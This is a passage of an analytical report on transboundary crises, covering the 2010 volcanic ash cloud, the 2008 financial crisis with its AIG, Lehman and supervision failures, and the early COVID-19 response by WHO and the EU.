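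Part of Europe's response was to shift the decision to airlines, which makes a joint decision by dozens of governments less necessary. ICAO guidance from 2012 lets an airline decide whether to fly through forecast ash, using its own risk assessment under the supervision of its national regulator. If the approach were fully harmonised, states would close airspace only in the immediate vicinity of a volcano and would recognise assessments approved by other countries. Europe had not reached that stage by March 2013, according to SKYbrary's *European Aviation Crisis Coordination Cell (EACCC)* (2025). The approach also depends on good information about engines, and in 2011 EASA was preparing rules that would require manufacturers to provide it.

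The cell has since run exercises on cyber attacks, a nuclear meltdown, power cuts and space weather. In February 2016 it simulated bombs at two European airports, a month before terrorists attacked Brussels airport, and in February 2019 it simulated a deadly flu-like illness. That exercise was of limited use when COVID-19 arrived a year later. The cell was built to coordinate aviation, and the pandemic started outside that sector. Its provisional review, EACCC (2021), concludes that the pandemic was a crisis of society as a whole, in which aviation had little influence. Governments announced decisions at the last minute, and some of the state focal points were not kept informed.

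The division of power that caused trouble in 2010 still exists. On 5 November 2026, more than a dozen passenger flights across Europe received bomb threats. The EU activated a mechanism for sharing security information, but its transport commissioner stressed that national authorities were mainly responsible for assessing threats and acting on them (Xinhua, 2026, *EU activates aviation security information-sharing mechanism following threats to flights*). A week later, the head of the airline Wizz Air called for a European body to lead the response (Lo Nostro and Kalia, 2026, *Wizz Air chief calls for Europe-wide coordination on bomb threats*).

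### The ash cloud against the eight conditions

Kuipers and Boin call the ash cloud a textbook example of a transboundary crisis. It meets most of the eight conditions, but its cause was never in doubt and it had a fairly clear beginning and end.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed boundaries | Yes | The closures spread across most of Europe and reached medicine, manufacturing and Kenyan farming. |
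| No clear start or end | Mostly no | The crisis began on 14 April and was largely over by 22 April, apart from the closures in May. |
| Slow build-up, then rapid escalation | Partly | The gap in knowledge about engines had existed since at least 1982, but the ash itself arrived within a day. |
| Obscure causes | No | Everyone knew that the volcano was the source. The uncertainty was about the ash's location, density and effects. |
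| Absent authority | Yes | Each state controlled its own airspace, but nobody could change the common rule for all of them. |
| Information mismatch | Yes | Governments had maps without concentrations, and engine makers had the tolerance data. |
| No ready-made solution | Yes, until 20 April | The only existing plan was to avoid all ash, and the safety limit had to be worked out during the crisis. |
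| Shared urgency | Yes | Passengers, airlines and governments all wanted a quick decision, although some governments were slow to show it. |

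## The financial crisis of 2008

The financial crisis that peaked in the autumn of 2008 began with losses on American home loans. It spread to banks across Europe, and then to employers, workers and governments that had no part in the lending. By that autumn, bankers and officials had spent more than a year trying to find out who held the losses, whereas the source of the 2010 ash cloud was obvious.

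The fullest official account is the January 2011 report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member panel that Congress created in 2009. By the time it was published, more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking. About four million families had lost their homes, and households had lost nearly $11 trillion of wealth.

### From mortgages to banks abroad

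A mortgage is a loan secured on a house, which the lender can take if the borrower stops paying. Subprime mortgages go to borrowers with weak credit records. A lender that keeps such a loan has good reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. Securitisation weakens that reason because the lender sells the loan to a bank. The bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors bonds, known as mortgage-backed securities, that are funded by the borrowers' instalments. The lender gets its money back at once and can lend it again.

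Banks divided these securities into tranches, or layers, that absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages. The junior tranche absorbs the first $5 million of losses, the middle tranche the next $15 million, and the senior tranche anything beyond that. If the pool loses $10 million, the junior tranche is worthless, the middle tranche loses a third of its value and the senior tranche loses nothing.

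Bankers then combined middle tranches from many pools and divided the payments from them into new tranches, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). The CDO's senior tranche usually received the top credit rating, AAA, which was justified only if the pools were unlikely to fail together. If house prices fall everywhere and every pool loses $20 million, every middle tranche is worthless, and so is the whole CDO, including its AAA tranche. Moody's, one of the three big rating agencies, gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

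Securitisation was meant to spread risk among investors around the world. It did so only in part, because the banks that built CDOs also kept many of the senior tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that senior executives at Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS apparently did not accept, or perhaps even understand, the risks of the products they were creating.

Short-term funding turned these losses into a panic. Investment banks paid for long-term securities with money they had to borrow again every day, much of it through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The security serves as collateral, which the lender keeps if the borrower does not pay. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Bear Stearns had $383.6 billion of liabilities and $11.8 billion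 of equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses. It was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. By one measure, the five largest American investment banks had as little as one dollar of capital for every 40 dollars of assets, so a fall of less than 3 per cent in the value of those assets could ruin them.

Banks and their lenders are tightly coupled. An overnight lender has reason to stop lending to a bank as soon as it doubts the bank's health, because waiting a day to find out earns the lender almost nothing and could cost a great deal. A bank that loses its funding has to sell securities quickly, which lowers their price. Other banks that hold the same securities then look weaker, and their own lenders start to worry.

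The seller of a credit default swap promises, for a regular fee, to compensate the buyer if a bond or loan defaults. The swap works much like insurance, except that the buyer need not own the bond or loan, and before the crisis the seller did not have to set aside reserves. Swaps encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities, since they could buy protection too. They also let banks build "synthetic" CDOs, which held no mortgages and were bets on other mortgage securities, so one bad loan could cause losses in several places.

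European banks had bought American mortgage securities, often with dollars borrowed for a few days or weeks, and some had bought swaps to protect themselves. On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities, and banks became reluctant to lend to one another. A month later, savers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender. Northern Rock had little to do with American subprime loans, but the panic reached it because it depended on the same short-term funding.

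### Car makers, jobs and public budgets

Credit also became scarce outside finance. The car industry, Boin's example of a crossed functional boundary, was especially vulnerable because most Americans buy cars on credit, and lenders raised much of that money by securitising car loans. Annual car and light-truck sales in the United States fell from about 16 million in 2007 to 10.4 million in 2009. In December 2008, the government lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from a fund that Congress had created for banks. Both companies still went bankrupt in 2009 and reorganised with more public money. They had been losing market share to foreign competitors for years, so the credit crunch was not the only cause of their bankruptcies.

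Employers in other industries cut staff as their sales and credit shrank. American unemployment doubled from 5 per cent at the end of 2007 to 10 per cent in October 2009. People who lost their jobs spent less and fell behind on their mortgages, which caused the banks further losses.

Governments then collected less tax and paid more in benefits, and some also took on their banks' debts. In the starkest case, Ireland's government guaranteed nearly all the liabilities of its main banks in September 2008. The country needed an international rescue in 2010, and its public debt rose from about a quarter of annual national output in 2007 to more than a full year's output in 2012. Boin writes that the economies of Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Greece collapsed along with that of the United States, but their crises had different origins. In Ireland and Spain, property lending ruined banks and then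 strained public budgets, while the Greek government had borrowed too much and misreported its deficits, which the crisis exposed.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

When lenders abandoned Bear Stearns in March 2008, JPMorgan Chase bought it, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, financed about $29 billion of its assets. Boin's 2018 statement that the bank "declared bankruptcy" is therefore mistaken. The authorities had protected Bear Stearns's creditors, which gave creditors of other investment banks some reason to expect the same.

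In September 2008, Barclays, a British bank, was ready to buy most of Lehman Brothers, a failing American bank. British rules required a shareholder vote before Barclays could guarantee Lehman's trades, and the British regulator would not waive the vote over a weekend. American officials wanted a sale, but British officials did not want to bring Lehman's risks into Britain. Both sides had defensible reasons, and no one had authority over both to decide.

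Lehman filed for bankruptcy in New York on 15 September. It had operated as one worldwide business but was legally a collection of separate companies, and more than 75 insolvency proceedings followed in different countries. Every evening, Lehman had moved its subsidiaries' spare cash to New York and returned it the next morning, but on the day of the bankruptcy the cash did not come back to London. The London administrators, whose legal duty was to that subsidiary's own creditors, had to work out what the subsidiary owned while clients demanded the return of their securities. Administrators in several countries later signed a protocol for sharing information, but those in London did not join.

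English and American courts even reached opposite conclusions about the same contract. Perpetual, an Australian trustee company, held notes linked to a Lehman swap. Under the contract, Lehman had first claim on the collateral, but the noteholders moved ahead of it if Lehman defaulted. English courts enforced the clause in 2009. In January 2010, a New York bankruptcy judge held that it broke American law because it took value from a company for going bankrupt. The trustee that held the collateral in London could not obey both rulings. The parties settled, and American courts later enforced similar clauses in other Lehman cases.

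### AIG and its regulator

The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the US government rescued American International Group (AIG), an insurance group with about $1 trillion in assets. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had sold credit default swaps from London and the United States. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, report that at the end of 2007 these swaps covered loans and securities with a face value of $527 billion. Most of the swaps were fairly safe. European banks had bought protection on $379 billion of loans mainly so that they could hold less capital. The dangerous swaps were the $78 billion on CDOs, many of which were backed by mortgages.

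AIG could lose money on these swaps even without a default, because many contracts required it to post collateral if the securities lost value, and more if a rating agency downgraded AIG itself. All three major agencies downgraded it on 15 September, and the collateral demands rose by $8.6 billion in a day.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral AIG had posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
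| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

AIG was also losing cash through a second business. Its life insurers lent bonds to banks in exchange for cash that the banks could soon ask for back. AIG put 65 per cent of this cash into securities that depended on house prices or on borrowers keeping up their payments. As confidence in AIG fell, the banks asked for their cash back, and AIG could not sell the securities at an acceptable price. McDonald and Paulson calculate that eight of AIG's eleven largest life insurance subsidiaries would have ended the year with negative capital without the rescue. The Fed lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September, and the government assistance available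 to the company eventually reached $182.3 billion.

Formally, AIG had a supervisor for the whole group, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that regulated savings banks, or thrifts. AIG had opened a small savings bank in 2000, and under American law this made the OTS the supervisor of the parent company. Finn (2010), a regional director of the OTS, testified in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* that the savings bank had assets of $1.1 billion, roughly a thousandth of the group's, and that regulators in more than 100 countries oversaw pieces of AIG. From 2006 the OTS brought some of these regulators together at annual meetings, and in January 2007 it gained recognition under European law as the equivalent of a group-wide supervisor.

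The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was not equipped to supervise AIG. ProPublica reported that the US Government Accountability Office had found in 2007 that the agency lacked the necessary expertise. *September 2008*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on AIG, describes a limited OTS review of the company's swaps in July 2007. Examiners judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a closer look. A week later, Goldman Sachs made its first demand for collateral. Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008) describes a letter of 10 March 2008 in which the OTS criticised AIG's oversight of its Financial Products unit. But the OTS began an in-depth review of the swaps only in September, ten days before AIG went to the Fed for help. John Reich, a former director of the OTS, compared the agency to "a gnat on an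 elephant" and told the inquiry that as late as that month he had "no clue" how large AIG's obligations were.

Finn's defence is that Congress designed these powers to protect the savings bank and its depositors, and that European recognition added nothing to them. This may be a fair reading of American law, but the OTS had sought the European role, and in doing so assured European officials that it supervised AIG and its subsidiaries as a group. It also examined Financial Products, which is hard to reconcile with having no authority over it.

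AIG's case therefore differs from the ash cloud, where no one had the power to change the common rule. In 2007, AIG clearly had a supervisor on paper, but not in practice. This may be worse than a visible gap, because other regulators have less reason to look into a company that already has a supervisor. Companies also had some choice of supervisor. In January 2008, Fed staff asked financial firms why they had avoided the Fed as their group supervisor. The main reason was that the Fed's supervision was more comprehensive than the alternatives, including the OTS (Fortune, 2011).

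A better federal supervisor might not have saved AIG. State insurance regulators had clear authority over its life insurers and knew the business well, yet the bond-lending programme still lost about $21 billion. Peirce, in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, uses these losses to challenge the idea that more oversight would prevent such crises. The losses are good evidence that a competent regulator can miss a danger, but weaker evidence against oversight in general, because the regulators had been pressing AIG to reduce the programme for a year before the rescue.

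### Ten hedged banks and one seller

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how each supervisor can do a reasonable job while the system becomes unsafe. Ten banks each own $8 billion of mortgage securities, and each buys $8 billion of protection from the same seller. The seller has $10 billion of capital.

Ten supervisors, one for each bank, check whether the seller could pay if their bank's securities became worthless. The seller could pay, because it would owe $8 billion and has $10 billion. Each supervisor concludes that the bank has hedged its risk, meaning that a gain on the swap would cancel a loss on the securities.

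However, the seller has promised $80 billion in total. If the securities lose 12.5 per cent of their value, it owes $10 billion, which uses up its capital. If they lose 25 per cent, it owes $20 billion, and each bank receives only $1 billion of the $2 billion it was due. All ten banks discover at the same moment that they were not fully hedged. Collateral demands could cause the seller to fail even earlier. The supervisors had accurate figures and made no arithmetical mistakes, but each saw only one contract, and the danger came from all the contracts combined.

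The seller's managers could have added up the contracts, and AIG even published a total. Its annual report for 2006 disclosed $483.6 billion of credit default swaps but gave no breakdown. McDonald and Paulson trace the first public disclosure of the swaps on mixed CDOs to a call with investors in August 2007. Analysts at the New York Fed, which did not supervise AIG, were becoming alarmed, and when the OTS told them in August 2008 that it was comfortable with AIG's access to cash, they disagreed. A New York Fed official did not email senior colleagues that AIG's risks were concentrated among the largest American and European banks until the evening of 12 September, four days before AIG ran out of options.

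### The warnings and the dissents

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Regulators and executives had seen, or could have seen, the rapid growth in subprime lending, rising house prices and household debt, and widespread reports of predatory loans. Executives at the lender Countrywide had recognised years earlier that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences". The head of Citigroup told the inquiry that a $40 billion holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

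Officials did see individual failures, but they interpreted them too narrowly. When two Bear Stearns hedge funds (lightly regulated funds that often invest with borrowed money) collapsed in June 2007, Fed officials discussed the case and regarded the funds as relatively unique, although many others held similar securities. That summer, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said publicly that the subprime trouble would be contained. In March 2008, days before Bear Stearns collapsed, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission said he was comfortable with the big investment banks' capital. And a month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what risks its more than 900,000 derivatives contracts created. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or an interest rate. Swaps are one kind.)

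Warnings look clearer to an inquiry than they did to the people who received them among many others. The majority's stronger evidence concerns powers that officials already had. The Fed could have set stricter mortgage standards without predicting a worldwide panic. It only had to notice that lenders were making loans that borrowers could not repay.

The commissioners disagreed about the causes. As PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported, only the six Democratic appointees supported the conclusions. The four Republican appointees wrote two dissents. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas thought the majority had put too much weight on American deregulation. Countries with quite different rules, including Britain, Spain and Ireland, had housing bubbles too, which pointed to a worldwide supply of cheap credit. The three listed ten causes, among them badly designed mortgages, too little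 capital and panic. Peter Wallison, dissenting alone, blamed American housing policy for pushing lenders towards risky borrowers and denied that credit default swaps had spread the crisis.

Hennessey and his colleagues have a point, because an explanation confined to the United States can't fully account for a bubble in Dublin. Their account is also compatible with much of the majority's, since cheap credit does more damage where supervision is weak. Wallison's main claim is harder to defend. The majority found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, had followed private lenders into risky loans. It also found that their borrowers fell behind far less often than similar borrowers whose loans others had securitised. Wallison is right that the protection AIG sold through swaps never failed, but that was only because the government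 paid. The dispute has never been fully settled, even though the investigators had subpoena powers and more than a year to work.

### Central banks take charge

Many foreign banks needed dollars in 2008 because they had bought dollar securities with short-term dollar loans that American lenders were no longer renewing. The European Central Bank could not create dollars, but the Fed could, and from December 2007 it provided them through swap lines. In a swap, the Fed gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two agree to reverse the exchange on a set date at the same rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its jurisdiction and bears the loss if they do not repay.

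The Fed's first swap lines were small, at $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for Switzerland. After Lehman failed, the Fed expanded them quickly, and in October 2008 it removed the limit for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Switzerland and Japan. Fourteen foreign central banks had lines by the end of that month. The amount outstanding peaked at about $580 billion in December, more than a quarter of the Fed's total assets. The foreign central banks repaid everything they had borrowed.

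The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines were the closest thing in this crisis to a worldwide response, but no treaty or international body organised them. The Fed decided who would get dollars. It gave Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore lines of $30 billion each, but refused a request from Iceland, whose banks were collapsing. The Fed had reasons for its choices, such as a country's importance to world finance, but it was accountable for them to the US Congress, not to Iceland.

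Central banks took responsibility for managing the crisis because they could act within hours and did not need parliaments to approve the money. The ECB went furthest beyond its usual role. In November 2010, its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to the Irish finance minister that emergency lending to Irish banks would continue only if the government requested a rescue programme, which came with spending cuts. In August 2011, as the ECB prepared to buy Italian government bonds, Trichet and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, asked Italy to change its pensions, labour law and budget, which elected governments normally decide.

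Boin calls this "centralization by stealth" and points to the impotence of the European Parliament. In the ECB's defence, European governments had deliberately made it independent and were too divided to act themselves. The ECB's intervention also worked. In July 2012 Draghi promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, and borrowing costs for Italy and Spain fell sharply before the ECB had bought any bonds under the programme that followed. But governments had granted the ECB independence so that it could control inflation, and that independence is a weaker justification for setting conditions on pensions. Political leaders also did not entirely win over the public. Lodge, in *TransCrisis lessons*, reports that leaders' explanations of the euro crisis were closer to newspaper opinion pieces than to citizens' views.

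### Reforms to authority and information

In April 2009, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from an earlier, smaller forum. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for dangers to the whole financial system and agree on common policies. Members can also use it to agree on who should do what, but its decisions are not binding.

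Some countries also moved authority between regulators. The United States abolished the OTS in 2011, gave the Fed supervision of the holding companies the OTS had overseen, and set up a council of regulators to watch for systemic risks. Lodge describes euro-area governments facing a Europe-wide banking crisis with mostly national rules. In 2014, the ECB took over direct supervision of the area's largest banks, and a separate board now handles banks that fail. These changes give specific bodies the formal right to act, but they may still lack the money. In *Q&A*, a November 2026 interview with the FSB's John Schindler, Wood (2026) listed China and the EU among the jurisdictions with a failing grade on their backstops for banks.

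Other reforms were meant to make it possible to add up contracts like those of the ten banks. In September 2009, the G20 agreed that traders should report privately negotiated derivatives to trade repositories, which are central databases of contracts. Standard contracts must also go through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. The G20 also backed a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for every company that trades. Without this code, a computer may fail to match two contracts from the same seller if the seller's name is written slightly differently in each.

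With these tools, a regulator with access to all ten contracts could find the $80 billion in an afternoon. Getting that access could be difficult, however, because the banks may report to different databases in different countries. Clearing would help more directly, because a clearing house has a record of every contract it handles and can demand collateral from the start. But AIG's swaps on CDOs were custom-made, so many would probably have been unsuitable for clearing. Clearing also concentrates risk in one company, so it becomes essential that the company does not fail.

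### What regulators still cannot see

Lending has meanwhile moved away from banks. Non-bank finance, which includes pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and private lenders, reached $256.8 trillion in 2024, according to the FSB's *Nonbank Financial Intermediation*. XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026) puts this at 51 per cent of global financial assets.

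In a July 2025 workplan, the FSB (2025) sorts problems with data on these firms into four kinds: some firms never report, some reports are poor, authorities do not always use the data they have, and the law often prevents them from sharing it. Family offices, which invest for wealthy families, may borrow heavily without reporting it to anyone. Hedge funds usually report only every quarter. Some derivatives records lack even the legal entity identifier. In 2015 the FSB had recommended collecting monthly worldwide figures on repos and securities lending, the two kinds of funding that failed at Bear Stearns and AIG. Collection began in 2019, but by May 2025 only Japan and Mexico were sending complete figures, while Australia and Canada were sending only the repo figures.

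The FSB chose one area for a trial, the use of borrowed money to trade government bonds. In a typical trade, a hedge fund buys a bond, sells a contract to deliver a similar bond later, and earns the small difference in price. It borrows most of the money through repos to make the profit worthwhile. If lenders withdraw, many funds have to sell government bonds at the same time. Leveraged investors sold government bonds rapidly in the United States in March 2020 and in Britain in September 2022.

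The trial has run into the obstacles it was meant to study. The FSB missed its mid-2026 target for publishing the results. According to HedgeCo.Net's *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026), it was preparing in November to consult the public on how to collect the data, which would push the work into 2027. Definitions differed between countries, and legal limits on sharing information had slowed the early efforts. *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026) also attributes the difficulty to data-sharing rules. Hedge funds have borrowed almost $3 trillion through repos, often from several banks each and through structures in places such as the Cayman Islands, so there may be no single bank or supervisor that sees a fund's full position. The ten supervisors in the example had the same problem, but unlike them, regulators now know what information they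 are missing.

### The financial crisis against the eight conditions

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed boundaries | Yes | Losses on American mortgages reached European banks, car makers and public budgets. |
| No clear start or end | Yes | The start could be the peak of American house prices in 2006, the funding panic of August 2007 or Lehman's failure, and euro-area governments were still in trouble in 2012. |
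| Slow build-up, then rapid escalation | Yes | Debt and risky lending grew for years, and then Lehman and AIG collapsed within two days of each other. |
| Obscure causes | Yes | Officials could not locate the losses during the crisis, and the commissioners disagreed about the causes afterwards. |
| Absent authority | Partly | Nobody could direct the response across borders, and AIG's supervisor could not do its job, but central banks took over much of the work. |
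| Information mismatch | Yes | Supervisors saw individual firms and contracts, while the danger came from the total and the links between them. |
| No ready-made solution | Partly | Emergency lending by central banks is an old remedy for panics, but nobody had a plan for the failure of a global investment bank or an insurer like AIG. |
| Shared urgency | From September 2008 | Officials had expected the trouble to stay contained. Even after Lehman failed, the House of Representatives rejected the $700 billion bank rescue before Congress passed it four days later. |

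## The COVID-19 pandemic

Infectious disease is one of the few fields in which governments had prepared for a transboundary crisis. By the end of 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) could declare an international emergency, 196 states had accepted the same binding rules on outbreaks, and software searched the world's news for reports of unusual illness. These systems detected COVID-19 within about a day of the first official notices in Wuhan. Yet most governments did little until March 2020, when the virus was already spreading among their own people.

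### What changed after SARS

The SARS epidemic of 2002–03 cost the world economy an estimated $60 billion. It also led governments to quickly conclude ten years of negotiations over the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks. They adopted a new version in 2005, which took effect in 2007.

Under these rules, a state must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours. If the event could become an international emergency, the state must report it to WHO within another 24 hours. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and there is a significant risk that it will lead to travel or trade restrictions. WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from other sources, such as the press. After consulting a committee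 of outside experts, WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern, an extraordinary event that threatens other states and may need a coordinated response.

This declaration is the highest alert WHO can issue, but it does little by itself. It lets the director-general issue recommendations, which states may ignore, and it releases no stockpile of equipment. The 2005 rules also set conditions that the director-general must meet before acting, and they forbid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. They protect trade for a good reason, because a government that expects other countries to close their borders may hide an outbreak. But as a result, the rules are more specific about what states should not do than about what they should do.

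*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, is the most detailed early account of the pandemic. WHO's director-general appointed the panel after member states asked for an independent review. The panel found that at least 11 expert bodies had published 16 reports on pandemic preparedness since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and that governments had never carried out most of their recommendations. None of the existing preparedness rankings, including one that put the United States first, predicted how well countries would cope with COVID-19. Boin, who compared several European responses, told Leiden University (2021) that all the countries in the study had pandemic plans and that the plans did not work at all.

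SARS prompted more reform in the countries it had hit hardest. Governments in East and South-East Asia set up clear chains of command for outbreaks and gave new central agencies responsibility for health protection.

### The alarm

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning, and WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about the news reports, the outbreak-reporting service ProMED posted a machine translation of the article, and WHO's China office noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission. *Crisis Management Performance and the European Union* (Boin and Rhinard, 2022) states that the Chinese government notified WHO on 31 December, but in the panel's chronology WHO found the news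 itself and then asked China to confirm it.

WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. Chinese scientists had isolated the virus by 7 January, and its genetic sequence became public on 11 January. Two days later, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. On 20 January, Chinese experts said on television that the disease was passing from person to person and that health workers had caught it. WHO had warned that this was possible. The panel thinks WHO could have gone further and told countries to assume it was happening, because new respiratory diseases of this kind should be presumed contagious until the evidence shows otherwise.

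WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree whether to recommend declaring an emergency. China locked down Wuhan on the second day of the meeting. The committee met again a week later, and on 30 January the director-general declared an emergency. There were then 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

The panel believes that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the committee's split delayed the declaration by about a week. But an earlier declaration would probably have changed little, because most governments ignored the one they got. The committee had said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing, but only a minority of countries took comprehensive measures. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month" and says governments held back because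 they did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting on uncertain evidence.

Waiting let the outbreak grow much larger. Reported cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to roughly 37,000 on 11 March, doubling about every five days. Some of the increase came from wider testing, but if cases do double every five days, a government that waits 30 days faces 64 times as many. Early testing policies also made the danger look smaller than it was. Many countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, which helps explain why most of the cases they found had a link to China.

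Many people did not realise that WHO had already issued its highest alert, and they pressed it to call the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal meaning in the regulations. WHO used the term on 11 March, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, and concerted government action finally followed. It is hard to know how much the term contributed, because hospitals in several countries were already filling up.

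### Threat and attention

In Europe, the threat and the attention people paid to it, the two key variables for Boin and colleagues, moved at very different speeds.

| Date in 2020 | The outbreak | Attention in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | China has identified a new coronavirus. | The EU's disease agency plays down the threat of a pandemic, and the EU activates its early warning system. |
| 17 January | Thailand and Japan have confirmed cases. | Few national officials join an online meeting of the EU's Health Security Committee. |
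| 22 January | Wuhan is about to lock down. | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, does not mention the virus in a speech at the World Economic Forum. |
| 29–30 January | WHO declares an emergency. | Two EU commissioners brief a nearly empty press room, as most journalists are covering Brexit. |
| 28 February | The virus is spreading in northern Italy. | Italy asks other EU countries for equipment and gets no offers. |
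| 11–17 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic. | EU governments adopt a joint strategy. |

Health officials noticed the virus within days, while political leaders took about two months. Boin and Rhinard call this the "warning paradox", meaning that the problem usually lies in getting politicians to recognise a threat and rarely in spotting it. They point to several distractions, including Brexit and a Turkish threat to abandon a refugee agreement with the EU. They also suggest that it did not help that Malta, a small country with a government scandal, held the EU's rotating presidency, but Croatia held it at the time.

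In September 2020, infections in the Netherlands rose again, and the cabinet imposed a partial lockdown only when they were out of control. Distraction and ignorance can't explain the delay, because by then every Dutch politician knew what the virus could do. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *How COVID-19 exposes the vulnerability of public leaders* explains it better by arguing that leaders risk blame for doing "too much, too soon" if they act early and "too little, too late" if they wait. The blame for acting early is immediate. Early measures that succeed also look excessive, because nobody sees the disaster they prevented.

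Some governments did act early. The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early and reacted comprehensively did much better than those that waited. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all pursued aggressive containment. Several of the early responders had learned from SARS or from MERS, a related disease. The evidence is limited because the panel chose countries partly for their very good or very bad results, and because New Zealand could close its borders more easily than Belgium. But the finding is consistent with how quickly cases double when a government waits.

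Vaccine research also began early. By 20 January, when there were fewer than 600 known cases worldwide, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) was already seeking out and funding vaccine candidates. Governments and charities had founded CEPI in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to pay for vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics. It had its own money and a narrow task, and it did not need parliamentary approval for closures.

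*Hiding in Plain Sight*, the paper that defined the creeping crisis, came out in April 2020 and opens with COVID-19, so the pandemic illustrates the concept more than it independently tests it. Experts had warned about the risk of a pandemic for years, and "creeping" describes that risk better than it describes the virus, which spread so quickly that Europe was in lockdown less than three months after the Wuhan notices.

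### Masks and closed borders

In early February, WHO's director-general warned that orders for face masks and protective suits would take four to six months to arrive. Some European countries were sending such equipment to China at the time. On 28 February, Italy asked for help through the EU's civil protection mechanism, which lets member states volunteer supplies to one another, but none did. National governments had not told the Commission that all of Europe was short of protective equipment, and Janez Lenarčič, the commissioner for crisis management, later said it realised this only then.

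Within a week, Germany had banned most exports of protective equipment and France had requisitioned masks. Both governments expected to need the masks soon and could not rely on their neighbours for more. But Italy's outbreak was ahead of most of Europe's, so masks would have protected more people there in early March than in storage elsewhere. Italy could have helped in return once its outbreak had slowed, but nobody could guarantee that it would. In mid-March, the Commission required permits for exports to countries outside the EU, and member states began to lift their restrictions on each other.

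France and Germany had sent Italy some masks directly by the end of March, but shipments through the EU mechanism arrived only on 21 April, 53 days after the request, when Italy had recorded more than 24,000 deaths. By April, 75 countries worldwide had restricted exports of medical supplies or medicines, and no international stockpile came close to meeting the need.

### From health to schools and budgets

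Governments slowed the virus mainly by keeping people apart, so the health crisis affected every institution that brings people together. In April 2020, school closures affected about 1.6 billion pupils. Factories and restaurants shut, tax revenue fell, and governments borrowed heavily to support companies and workers. The EU suspended its limits on national deficits and relaxed the rules on company subsidies that it normally enforces strictly. It also supported collapsing food markets. Member states closed borders within the EU without consulting one another, which delayed goods, including protective equipment.

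Bodies of medical experts came to influence decisions on education, work and travel. In Sweden, primary schools stayed open, as the Public Health Agency advised. The Dutch government's outbreak advisers saw little medical reason to close schools in mid-March, but the cabinet closed them within days after pressure from hospital specialists, teachers and parents. Even there, people argued mostly about infection. The experts were not trying to run the schools, but they had figures when few others did. Epidemiologists could roughly estimate how many infections a closure would prevent, while education ministries had no comparable estimate of how much months without school would harm a child.

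Boin and Rhinard observe that the EU focused on borders even after the virus had crossed them, because it had legal authority over borders but very little over health.

### How well the EU performed

Boin and Rhinard assess the EU against three criteria that crisis researchers normally apply to national governments.

- **Detection:** whether the EU recognised the available information about the threat and passed it to political leaders clearly and in time. The warning systems worked, but leaders did not act on them.
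- **Mobilisation:** how quickly the EU gathered resources, and whether they matched the problem. After a slow start, the EU did very well.
- **Publicness:** whether leaders explained and debated their choices in public, especially choices between competing values. There was very little public discussion, and the transparency of decisions was weak at best.

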